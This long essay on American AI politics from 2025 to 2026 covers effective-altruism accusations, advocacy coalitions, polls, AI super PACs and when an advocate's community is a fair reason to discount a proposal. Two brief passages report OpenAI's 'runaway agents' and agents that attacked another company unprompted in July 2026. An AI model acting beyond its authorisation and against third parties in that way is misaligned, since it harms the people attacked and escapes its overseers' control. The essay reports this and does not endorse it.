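Garcia and Matthew Raine told their stories to a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Hawley worries about children, workers and the power of technology companies. He has proposed banning AI companions for minors and, with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, requiring government testing of advanced models before release. In September 2025 he told a conservative conference that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". A year later the Pentagon used the word "Americanism" to argue against AI regulation.

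Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, objects to job losses, the tech industry's political power and the threat to religious values. In September 2026 he appeared with Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont. Both wanted strict limits on AI, but TPR reported that Sanders asked for an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI. Bannon has his own broadcast, *War Room*, and Hawley has his own voters and campaign donors.

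### The Statement on Superintelligence

Many of these people agreed on one sentence. In October 2025 they signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the institute's list of notable signatories, who include:

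| Background | Signatories |
|---|---|
| AI research | Hinton, Bengio and Russell |
| Other academic fields | The physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather; the economist Daron Acemoğlu |
| National security | Mike Mullen, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser |
| Religion | Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim |
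| Conservative media | Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck |
| Business | Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson |
| Public life and the arts | Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland; Prince Harry and Meghan; the actor Stephen Fry |

The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign a letter on AI safety. One copy of the statement's website shows 71,390 signatures and the institute's list of letters shows 134,015, presumably because the two pages were saved at different times.

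Few of the people in the table are known as effective altruists, so people can want superintelligence stopped without joining the movement. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, which makes it easier to sign. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

The Future of Life Institute helped bring the signatories together by writing to people and publishing their names. Most of its money comes from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin donated in 2021. It also interprets its evidence in its own favour. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the institute's poll had found that 5 per cent supported the present lack of regulation. The other 95 per cent would include anyone who wasn't sure.

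In January 2026 the institute gathered about 90 political and civic leaders in New Orleans to write a Pro-Human AI Declaration. The AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, signed it, as did Bannon, Beck and the Progressive Democrats of America. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile account of these alliances, concedes that their organisers did not create Bannon's and Beck's views but "harvested them". That seems right, and organisers of most political coalitions do the same.

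### Humans First

Humans First is the hardest group to classify, because people from an AI safety group with effective altruist funding set it up and Trump's supporters now run it. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes how it began. Joe Allen, who had worked on Bannon's *War Room*, opposed transhumanism because he thought it set human inventions above God's creation. He never believed AI would kill everyone, but he thought conservatives could work with people who did. In 2025 he began to discuss a new movement with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety. Zhang and a colleague incorporated it in January 2026, and the center lent it money. It launched in March as a nonpartisan movement with a left wing and a right wing.

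The Dossier accused Humans First that month of astroturfing, or presenting a funded campaign as a grassroots movement. It complained that the group's website didn't say who had incorporated the group, and that nearly everyone on its Instagram account worked for organizations close to effective altruism. The article also called Humans First a "censorship vehicle", but quoted no proposal from the group to control speech. Its author, Jordan Schachtel, advises Innovation Council Action, which promotes American AI companies. Transformer discloses that it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Both accounts therefore come from interested parties, but they largely agree about who founded the group.

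In April Humans First became a purely conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs another AI safety group, had suggested her when staff at the Center for AI Safety asked him who could lead their conservative wing. Kremer told the Washington Examiner, in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that she had joined because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults commit crimes or kill themselves. She said of Dustin Moskovitz, "We have not taken any money from him. I don't know who he is." She told Transformer that she hadn't heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier.

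Moskovitz had probably supported Humans First indirectly, because Open Philanthropy's grants had helped fund the Center for AI Safety, but nobody has shown that he paid the group directly. Kremer says the group has not yet repaid the loan but won't say how large it is.

In a real alliance, the partners have their own reasons for taking part, know who is paying, and can act against each other's wishes. Kremer has her own reason, which is concern for children, and her new staff mostly come from Trump's campaigns. Humans First has also started fighting data centres, which AI safety groups have not traditionally prioritised. When Transformer's reporter joined one of its protests in New Jersey, the 30 or so people there ranged from Democrats to Republicans. Hardly any knew much about Humans First, and they had come because they didn't want a data centre in their town.

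Other evidence favours the critics. In May more than 60 of Trump's supporters signed a Humans First letter asking him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. That is an old AI safety proposal, and a parent worried about chatbots would be unlikely to ask for it first. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that worries about jobs and surveillance could be "the gateway that gets x-risk [existential risk] on the table". Advocates who think this way have a reason to start groups whose members care about other issues.

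The launch looks somewhat like astroturfing, since the group claimed to speak for everyday people but its website did not say who had incorporated it. The organisation now looks more like an alliance, but it would be easier to judge if Kremer published the loan agreement, which might show whether the center has any say in what she does. A columnist for The New Republic defended the founders, saying they had fostered the group and then handed it over. Schachtel replied, in The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I’m an AI Zealot*, that nobody can hand over a grassroots movement. He has a point about how the group began, but Kremer's previous movement, the Tea Party, also mixed real local anger with rich donors' money, and Schachtel accepts that much conservative scepticism about AI is "entirely genuine".

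### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

AI companies have used similar methods. After Newsom vetoed the chatbot bill, Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on child-safety rules, and OpenAI responded with a rival measure. The two agreed on a compromise in January 2026. Some child-safety groups objected that it would shield AI companies from liability. The sponsors put it on hold in February and turned to the legislature instead. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition then emerged to support that effort. As of April, OpenAI was its only funder and had pledged $10 million.

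In March the coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse its priorities. Some later said they hadn't known how deeply OpenAI was involved.

| | Humans First | Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Center for AI Safety staff and Joe Allen | A joint effort by OpenAI and Common Sense Media |
| Known money | A loan of undisclosed size from the center | OpenAI's pledge of $10 million |
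| Backer's interest | Wants stricter regulation of AI | Sells chatbots that the rules would cover |
| What supporters knew | Local protesters knew little beyond the group's name | Some groups didn't know OpenAI's role |
| Signs of independence | Trump campaign veterans run it; it fights data centres | At least two groups left when they learned who was paying |

OpenAI's case is the more troubling of the two because the company was paying for a campaign about its own regulation, and some of the people it wanted as allies didn't know. The priorities were fairly uncontroversial, if vague. A group that agreed with them had no reason to change its mind about child safety when it heard about the money, but good reason to ask what OpenAI expected to gain from the final law.

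### Have they hidden their ties?

Critics also accuse effective altruists of dropping the name while keeping the programme. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, while David Sacks was attacking the movement's donors. It said the change reflected that it now ran funds other philanthropists could join and did not rely only on Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The new name would do little to hide a link to effective altruism, since the old one didn't mention the movement either, and the organisation announced the change publicly and still publishes its grants. The Dossier has used the new name in its attacks.

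The denials by Anthropic's leaders are harder to judge. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told WIRED that she didn't identify with the terminology of effective altruism, and that her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". But the website for her 2017 wedding to Karnofsky said they were both excited about effective altruism, and asked guests to donate to charities that GiveWell recommended. Her brother Dario was an early signer of the Giving What We Can pledge. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the company "basically an EA organization".

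The Amodeis seem more likely to have dropped the effective altruist label because it had become embarrassing, while keeping many of the beliefs, than to have changed their minds. Sam Bankman-Fried gave them a strong reason to leave the movement, but if their views had changed much, one would expect their conduct to have changed too. Anthropic's founders still say that the company exists because of the danger of AI, and they have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Dropping the label isn't lying, because effective altruism has no membership list and people belong only if they say they do. But Daniela Amodei's answer was less than frank, since anyone who asks about her ties to effective altruism would want to know that she was once enthusiastic about it.

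There is better evidence of concealment at Irreplaceable, a protest group that started in August 2026 and planned student walkouts at more than 100 colleges. According to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, the group offered organisers $2,000 a week but named no donors on its public pages. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety and had helped to organise a Humans First meeting in New York that March. The day before the launch, the founder of an AI safety fellowship told the effective altruist community that Irreplaceable had originated at the center, but students could not learn this from the group's website.

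Some of the movement's political money also comes from undisclosed donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action, which campaigns for transparency from AI companies, had passed at least $5.5 million to political committees without naming the donors. American law allows this, and groups across the political spectrum do it. Changed beliefs can't explain why a group keeps its present donors secret. Some donors may fear harassment, and others may expect that voters would trust the message less if they knew who had paid for it.

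## Does the accusation change what voters and lawmakers do?

A donor who hides a gift presumably thinks voters care who pays for a campaign, and critics who publicise effective altruists' money are assuming the same. There is plenty of evidence that critics use the accusation, but much less that it has changed anybody's vote. It could influence a few hundred legislators and their staff even if it has no effect on voters who have never heard of the people accused.

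### How many Americans have heard of effective altruism?

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Twelve per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8 per cent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented to catch people who say they recognise anything that sounds plausible. The survey asked people who said they understood effective altruism to explain it in their own words. From those answers, the researchers estimated that only 1 to 2 per cent of adults had really heard of it, or less than 1 per cent counting only unambiguous answers. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had embarrassed the movement, was much better known, at 20 per cent.

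Among the few people who knew of the movement, 65 to 70 per cent had a positive view and 20 to 28 per cent a negative one, depending on how strictly the researchers defined awareness. In the previous wave, *Pulse 2024*, the figures under the strictest definition were 51 and 38 per cent. Rethink Priorities found no reliable difference between the waves despite the apparent improvement. The group who knew of the movement was small, since 1 per cent of 5,600 people is 56.

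The researchers also described effective altruism to people who hadn't heard of it. Fifty-seven per cent liked the idea and 7 per cent disliked it. Fifty per cent of Republicans were positive, compared with 67 per cent of Democrats, and Republicans' opinion had fallen more than most since 2024. The description was favourable, beginning with evidence and doing good and mentioning AI only at the end. The White House memo's description, about putting foreigners before citizens, would presumably have got a different response.

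Pollsters don't seem to have repeated these questions since the Pentagon began its campaign in September 2026. Forlini wondered whether the attacks would neutralise the movement or give it its biggest platform yet. But even if genuine awareness had risen tenfold, about four in five Americans still wouldn't know what the Pentagon was talking about. Awareness was higher among people who had attended elite universities, a group that probably includes many journalists and congressional aides.

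### Did opinion on AI move?

A Pew Research Center survey in June 2025 found that half of the supporters of each major US party felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A Gallup survey that spring found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) cites a June 2025 poll in which 84 per cent of New York respondents supported the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety bill.

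Three polls from the autumn of 2026 give figures by party. *Trump and AI* is a one-page summary of a poll of 1,007 likely voters, interviewed on 15 and 16 September, just as the administration's campaign was starting. It deserves less weight because it doesn't name its pollster. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published their poll in early October, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos published theirs later that month, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

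| Poll | Opinion | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 76% | 80% | 73% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% | about 75% | about 50% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 57% | 63% | 47% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk that AI causes human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% |

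After several weeks of attacks on "doomers", most Americans still wanted more control over AI. According to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* and a Czech report on the Ipsos poll, majorities in both parties said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Two-thirds of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

The gap between the parties looks wider than in 2025, as one would expect if the campaign had reassured Republicans. But the questions were different, and many Republicans may have followed Trump when he rejected a slowdown, without hearing anything about effective altruism. OpenAI's runaway agents and the fight over data centres were also in the news. To isolate the accusation's effect, one would at least need to ask similar people the same question before and after they heard the accusation. Forlini wrote that hostility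 to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, but the Politico poll she cited measures how many people were worried, not whether that number had risen.

The Ipsos figures also bear on David Sacks's theory that donors manufactured the public's fear of AI. Seventy-three per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, and 65 per cent saw a high risk of mass job losses. Extinction, the danger effective altruist donors are best known for worrying about, came last of the five risks at 33 per cent. Donors may have helped to spread that fear, but they probably don't explain why a truck driver worries about self-driving trucks.

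### What experiments on backers and donors have found

No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling voters that effective altruists support an AI bill changes their opinion of it. The closest research is about political parties and campaign donors.

In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge a welfare policy. Some read about generous benefits and others about stingy ones, and Cohen varied which party he said supported the plan. Students mostly followed their party, even when it backed a plan that contradicted their usual principles, and they denied that the party's position had influenced them. By contrast, John Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) found that when people read a fuller description of a health policy, its content generally affected their opinions at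 least as much as the parties' positions did.

Naming a group's donors can also make its advertisements less effective. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found that people shown an outside group's attack advertisement were more supportive of the candidate it attacked if they then learned who had funded the group. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that advertisements from unknown groups worked better than candidates' own, and that disclosing donors could reduce this advantage.

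So naming the backers of an AI bill could plausibly change some people's minds. But Cohen's students already had opinions of Democrats and Republicans, whereas few voters have any feelings about effective altruists. A critic must first explain who they are and why they are bad. Calling the backers "billionaires" or naming Anthropic would probably work faster. Bullock's result also suggests that the label would matter less to people who know what the bill does, which should include the legislators voting on it.

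### The two AI super PACs

The 2026 elections were the first in which groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate spent heavily. They spent mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but must report their donors. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, published by Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) traced the money. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the final spending and results.

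| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter safety and transparency rules |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife: $125 million together | Anthropic, $40 million |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
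| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Anthropic gave money to Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Leading the Future's donors are public, but it reportedly spent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

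The campaign advertisements give little sign that either side thought effective altruism would move voters. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future's network praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's network did much the same. One of its advertisements, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), commended an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies. The Gober advertisement came closest to the subject of AI, with a line about investing in technology to "defeat China", according to Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026).

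None of the advertisements quoted in these reports mentions effective altruism, though others may have. Campaigns that spend millions usually test their messages, so the omission suggests that pro-industry consultants thought the accusation would do little to persuade a mass audience.

A third group, Innovation Council Action, might have tried the accusation. Sacks endorsed the group, one of its advisers has written attacks on effective altruism, and it promised to spend $100 million on Trump's AI agenda. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no sign that the group had spent anything on elections by June 2026.

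### Alex Bores's primary

Leading the Future opposed only one candidate, Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in a safely Democratic Manhattan district. Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that the group had pledged at least $10 million against him, and that other politicians would learn from the race "whether AI can be checked at all".

Leading the Future attacked Bores mainly over issues other than effective altruism. Its early advertisements concerned his former job at Palantir, which works for immigration enforcement, and he sent the group a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of making false statements (City & State (2026)). Bores said he had left Palantir over that work. Later advertisements also attacked his support from rival super PACs. The group's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, once told reporters that Bores was "bought and sold" by Anthropic,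 its investors, "the Effective Altruist community" and dark-money groups. His statement quoted in the Associated Press' *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) named the others but left out effective altruists.

Vlasto had a point about the money. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, while groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million for him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* attributes $2.5 million of the pro-Bores spending to DREAM NYC, whose backers included AI workers and people linked to effective altruism. One reader commented on the article that Bores would be more credible if he weren't "taking millions from Anthropic". Bores didn't control that spending, but the comment shows how naming a well-known company can damage an advocate without any mention of moral philosophy.

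Bores lost on 23 June with 35 per cent of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39 per cent. The result is not good evidence that the accusation worked, because Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and Governor Hochul, as well as at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. The attacks may even have helped Bores by making him better known. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 per cent on the eve of the vote. The industry also did not gain an obvious ally. In his victory speech, quoted by Fortune (2026), Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs or the environment.

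### The November midterms

About 85 per cent of Leading the Future's candidates won in November, compared with 59 per cent of Public First's. But Leading the Future had backed many people in safe seats who had hardly any record on AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept shortly before the vote. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A group that mostly supports likely winners will have a high win rate whether or not its advertisements persuade anyone.

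The AI industry's largest general-election bet failed when Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. A super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future had spent more than $4 million on Graham. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

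Public First could also point to Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who both wrote state AI laws and won House seats with its help. Critics had for more than two years accused Wiener of serving effective altruists. His victory shows that a candidate can survive the accusation, but San Francisco voters were never likely to reject a Democrat over the Trump administration's dislike of his allies.

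Voters were focused on issues other than the accusation. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, emphasises anger over data centres, which helped Democrats win control of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe Democrats who won in Texas and Ohio partly by exploiting unease about data centres. These campaigns were about electricity bills, jobs and the power of rich men far more than superintelligence. AI safety advocates benefited from the public mood, but they can't claim that voters endorsed their programme.

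### What lawmakers have done

Legislators have repeated the accusation. Senator Ted Cruz used it against RAND, and critics have used it against the FRONTIER Act. Legislators who changed position because of it are much harder to find. Bores claimed that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive seats to avoid talking about AI. If they did, the reason was probably the industry's money, and many Democrats ignored the advice.

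Even that money had limited effect. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulation. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective said after the election that members of Congress would now be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending, according to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit.

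The accusation could still matter in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, made this point after the election. Supporters of an AI law will need some Republican votes, and Republican senators are more vulnerable than most people to pressure from a White House that treats AI safety as the project of a hostile sect. A few senators could stop a bill by declining to sponsor it, without their reasons becoming public.

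### What has changed for advocates

There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of somebody losing a government post because of ties to effective altruism, although there would be no record of people whom officials quietly passed over. Protests against Paul Christiano's appointment at NIST in 2024 failed, and he still worked there more than two years later. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business because of the limits it set on the use of Claude, not because of its founders' beliefs.

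The best-documented case of donors pulling back is on the other side of the debate, at Leading the Future. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Greg Brockman backed out of giving it another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor it had named, said in October that he wouldn't give again. The evidence for safety groups is more indirect. Amy Kremer of Humans First was quick to say that she had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, which suggests that his name is a liability among conservatives, but she didn't say that he had offered any.

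Advocates have changed how they talk about themselves more than what they ask for. The Amodeis stopped using the name "effective altruism". When Sacks attacked Open Philanthropy in 2025, its spokesperson told Roytburg that technology had "drastically improved human well-being" before saying that AI carried risks. Public First ran advertisements about drug companies and Trump rather than AI, but this is not evidence of the same caution, because Leading the Future, which nobody accuses of effective altruism, also avoided the subject of AI.

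Some supporters were careful about the association with effective altruism well before the Pentagon's campaign. In 2025 one of them posted an appeal on the effective altruism forum for donations to Bores, then replaced it with a link to another site, explaining that people unfamiliar with the forum might otherwise think the appeal spoke for the whole community.

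## When is an advocate's community a fair reason to discount a proposal?

Suppose a legislator learns that the people who drafted an AI safety bill all know each other through effective altruism. Whether this should affect her vote depends on how much of their case she has to take on trust. If they want companies to publish their safety tests, she can read the clause and consider its likely effects herself. If they tell her that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, she probably can't check the claim, so it matters who they are and how they came to believe it.

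### Two fallacies

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by its origin when that origin has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose her seat. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position had cost her donations instead, we might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make it right either. People who admire Jacob Coxon for resigning from Anthropic could easily mistake that admiration for evidence that his views are right.

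An ad hominem argument attacks the person instead of the view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes three versions, and all of them appear in the dispute over AI:

- The abusive version rejects a view because its holder has some bad quality. Somebody arrested for hunting without a licence may still have a good plan for the wetlands, and members of a "wacky cult" may still have a good plan for auditing AI companies.
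- The circumstantial version rejects a view because it suits its holder. A factory owner's study of his own pollution may be sound even though he benefits from it.
- The *tu quoque* ("you too") version rejects advice because the adviser doesn't follow it. The investor Marc Andreessen comes close to this when he tells readers to watch the actions, not the words, of people who warn about AI while building it. Their conduct is a fair reason to doubt that they are sincere, but a smoker can be right about cigarettes.

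Klement points out that a belief's origin can support it more easily than discredit it. If somebody with good eyesight saw a cat on a mat in daylight, there is probably a cat on the mat. But if the belief came from a toy that answers yes or no at random, we learn nothing about whether it is true, since the toy is right about half the time. To show that a belief is probably false, a critic would need a source that is wrong more often than it is right, and such sources are rare. So even if LessWrong were a terrible place to learn about AI, its readers' opinions would be worthless as evidence, but that would not show that AI is safe.

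### When we rely on somebody's word

The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. A known liar's testimony deserves little credit, but his argument may be valid, and we can check it without trusting him. The 2023 statement on extinction risk was almost entirely testimony. It was one sentence with no argument, and people took it seriously because of who had signed it, so critics were entitled to ask about the signatories.

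They were also entitled to offer another explanation for the signatures. Someone who says "so many scientists are worried that there must be something in it" assumes that evidence caused the worry, so he is already reasoning from the origin of a belief. A critic may answer that the worry spread through shared grants and friendships, and Klement argues that this kind of reply is not a fallacy. If the reply is correct, it defeats the argument from the number of worried scientists but does not affect the other arguments for the danger. It is a poor explanation of Geoffrey Hinton's worry, which came from comparing digital computers with brains, and a better one for a student who joined a campus group and adopted its views.

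In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested looking at their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record. The arguments are often the hardest to use, because they depend on technical claims that a layperson can't assess. But she may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman considers this a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a polished debater can give the same impression. A listener could reasonably think less of a critic who responds to a technical argument by naming its author's donor, because that leaves the argument unanswered.

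### How much is agreement worth?

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' answers. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have another. The three are equally good at logic, so two against one seems decisive. But the student then remembers seeing Chad copy from Beth, which means each answer has only one person's reasoning behind it.

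The same reasoning applies to endorsements of a claim about AI. In a hypothetical example, a legislator starts out 10 per cent confident that some risk is serious, which means odds of 1 to 9. If an expert is three times as likely to endorse the claim when the risk is serious as when it isn't, each independent endorsement triples the odds.

| Independent endorsements | Odds that the risk is serious | Confidence |
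|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Three | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| Four | 81 to 9 | 90% |
| Five | 243 to 9 | 96% |

Now suppose that all five experts are repeating one source and would have repeated whatever it said. Once the legislator has heard from one of them, she can predict what the other four will say, so they give her no new information. She should multiply the odds by three only once, which brings her confidence to 25 per cent. If another expert then reaches the same conclusion without using that source, the odds triple again and her confidence rises to 50 per cent.

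This supports the critics up to a point. A legislator who mistook the repeaters for independent experts would be 96 per cent confident when she should be 25 per cent confident. But discovering the mistake shouldn't take her back to 10 per cent unless the original source is worthless too. To go lower, she needs evidence on the other side. A well-informed sceptic who is three times as likely to dismiss the risk if it isn't serious as if it is would bring her from 25 per cent back to 10. Sceptics can copy each other as well, so five who all rely on one investor's essay should count as one source.

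People's judgments can also be linked without anyone copying anyone else. Barnett describes a woman who tells a chicken's sex by how it moves its head and millions of others who tell it by how the bird walks. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time. If she says a bird is female and the millions say it is male, it is about equally likely to be either, because everyone in the larger group makes the same mistakes. Likewise, if thousands of people fear AI because of Bostrom's argument about goals and resources, a flaw in that argument would mislead all of them.

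Few people simply copy others' beliefs. Barnett discusses an objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who argues that people add some support to an answer if they check it, or check that its source is reliable, before adopting it. Holden Karnofsky spent years looking for a good reply to MIRI's argument before he accepted much of it. His agreement is stronger evidence than that of someone convinced by one essay, even though both got the idea from the same source.

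The example leaves out several other things:

- The starting figure and the ratio of three are guesses, and real experts don't all deserve equal weight.
- People who disagree rarely sign anything. If the organisers of a letter asked a hundred experts and five signed, the silence of the other 95 is evidence too.
- Philosophers dispute the rule itself. David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), accepted that counting heads is often a bad idea but denied Goldman's general principle about opinions that aren't independent. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, works through three cases to show that combining two experts' opinions depends on what one already believes about how the experts are related.
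- Confidence that a risk is serious doesn't settle what to do. Ten per cent may be enough to justify an audit, while 96 per cent may not justify a badly designed ban.

A community that wants political influence has a reason to make its members sound alike. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied earlier research on epistemic communities to AI researchers and listed conditions under which such groups persuade governments. One is being a more cohesive and certain coalition than their competitors. If members reach that cohesion by deferring to each other, their agreement looks more impressive to a legislator, even though each member's opinion adds less information.

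### Bootleggers and Baptists

Testimony is also weaker when the speaker profits from being believed. If a salesman would praise his product whether or not it worked, his praise shouldn't change anyone's mind. People who warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry or group shapes rules for its own benefit, apply this suspicion to AI companies that ask for regulation.

The best-known account of how this happens is Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle, an economist, began reviewing proposed regulations for the American government in 1976 and expected to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of those rules. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they disapprove of drinking, while bootleggers, who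 sell alcohol illegally, support them because their competitors have to close for the day.

Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), added that the bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than its principle. They want a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, for example, but not a ban on drinking it. He listed some signs of their influence, such as stricter standards for new factories than for old ones, exemptions for whatever already exists, and rules that prescribe a particular technology. In 1977 Congress required costly scrubbers on all new coal-fired power stations, including those that burned clean coal, which pleased both environmentalists and the producers of dirty coal. Sometimes a plain limit on output is enough to benefit producers. When the government protected the spotted owl in the early 1990s, the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000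 acres of its own land. But more than five million acres of federal forest also closed to logging, timber prices soared, and the company's quarterly profit rose by 81 per cent.

Andreessen applied the theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay his firm a16z published in June 2023. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he used "Baptists" for people who spread moral panic about AI and "Bootleggers" for those who take advantage of it. His main example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which he said reformers promoted as a way to break up banks that were "too big to fail", though those banks are now much larger. Their growth fits his theory but doesn't show that the law caused it.

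Andreessen's argument about AI, which newsletters and officials have since repeated, goes roughly like this:

1. Safety rules cost money, and large companies can afford them more easily than small ones.
2. The leading AI companies therefore gain from rules that hold back their rivals.
3. Sincere advocates make these rules respectable.
4. The resulting law will therefore protect the leading companies, whatever the advocates intended.

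This argument doesn't depend on effective altruists' philosophy and would apply equally to advocates with a different one. The Dossier, for example, grants that most "doomers" are sincere but says they all agree that people like them should be in charge of AI. That claim is wrong about MIRI, whose proposed treaty would stop both Anthropic and start-ups from training new frontier models.

Andreessen also stretched the theory by counting salaried safety researchers as bootleggers because they are "paid to be doomers". Yandle's bootleggers profit from having fewer competitors. A researcher who lives on grants has a financial reason to keep people worried, but she doesn't sell AI and gains nothing when a start-up fails. That is a reason to check her claims about danger, but it is weak evidence about whom a law would protect.

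Andreessen himself wrote that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives" and that readers should consider the arguments on their merits. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply to his essay, accuses him of psychoanalysing his opponents and offering only one sentence on the actual issue, his claim that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. This is a little unfair, since he also asked what evidence could prove the fear of AI wrong. But his claim about goals looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company without anyone asking them to.

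### Which companies supported the rules?

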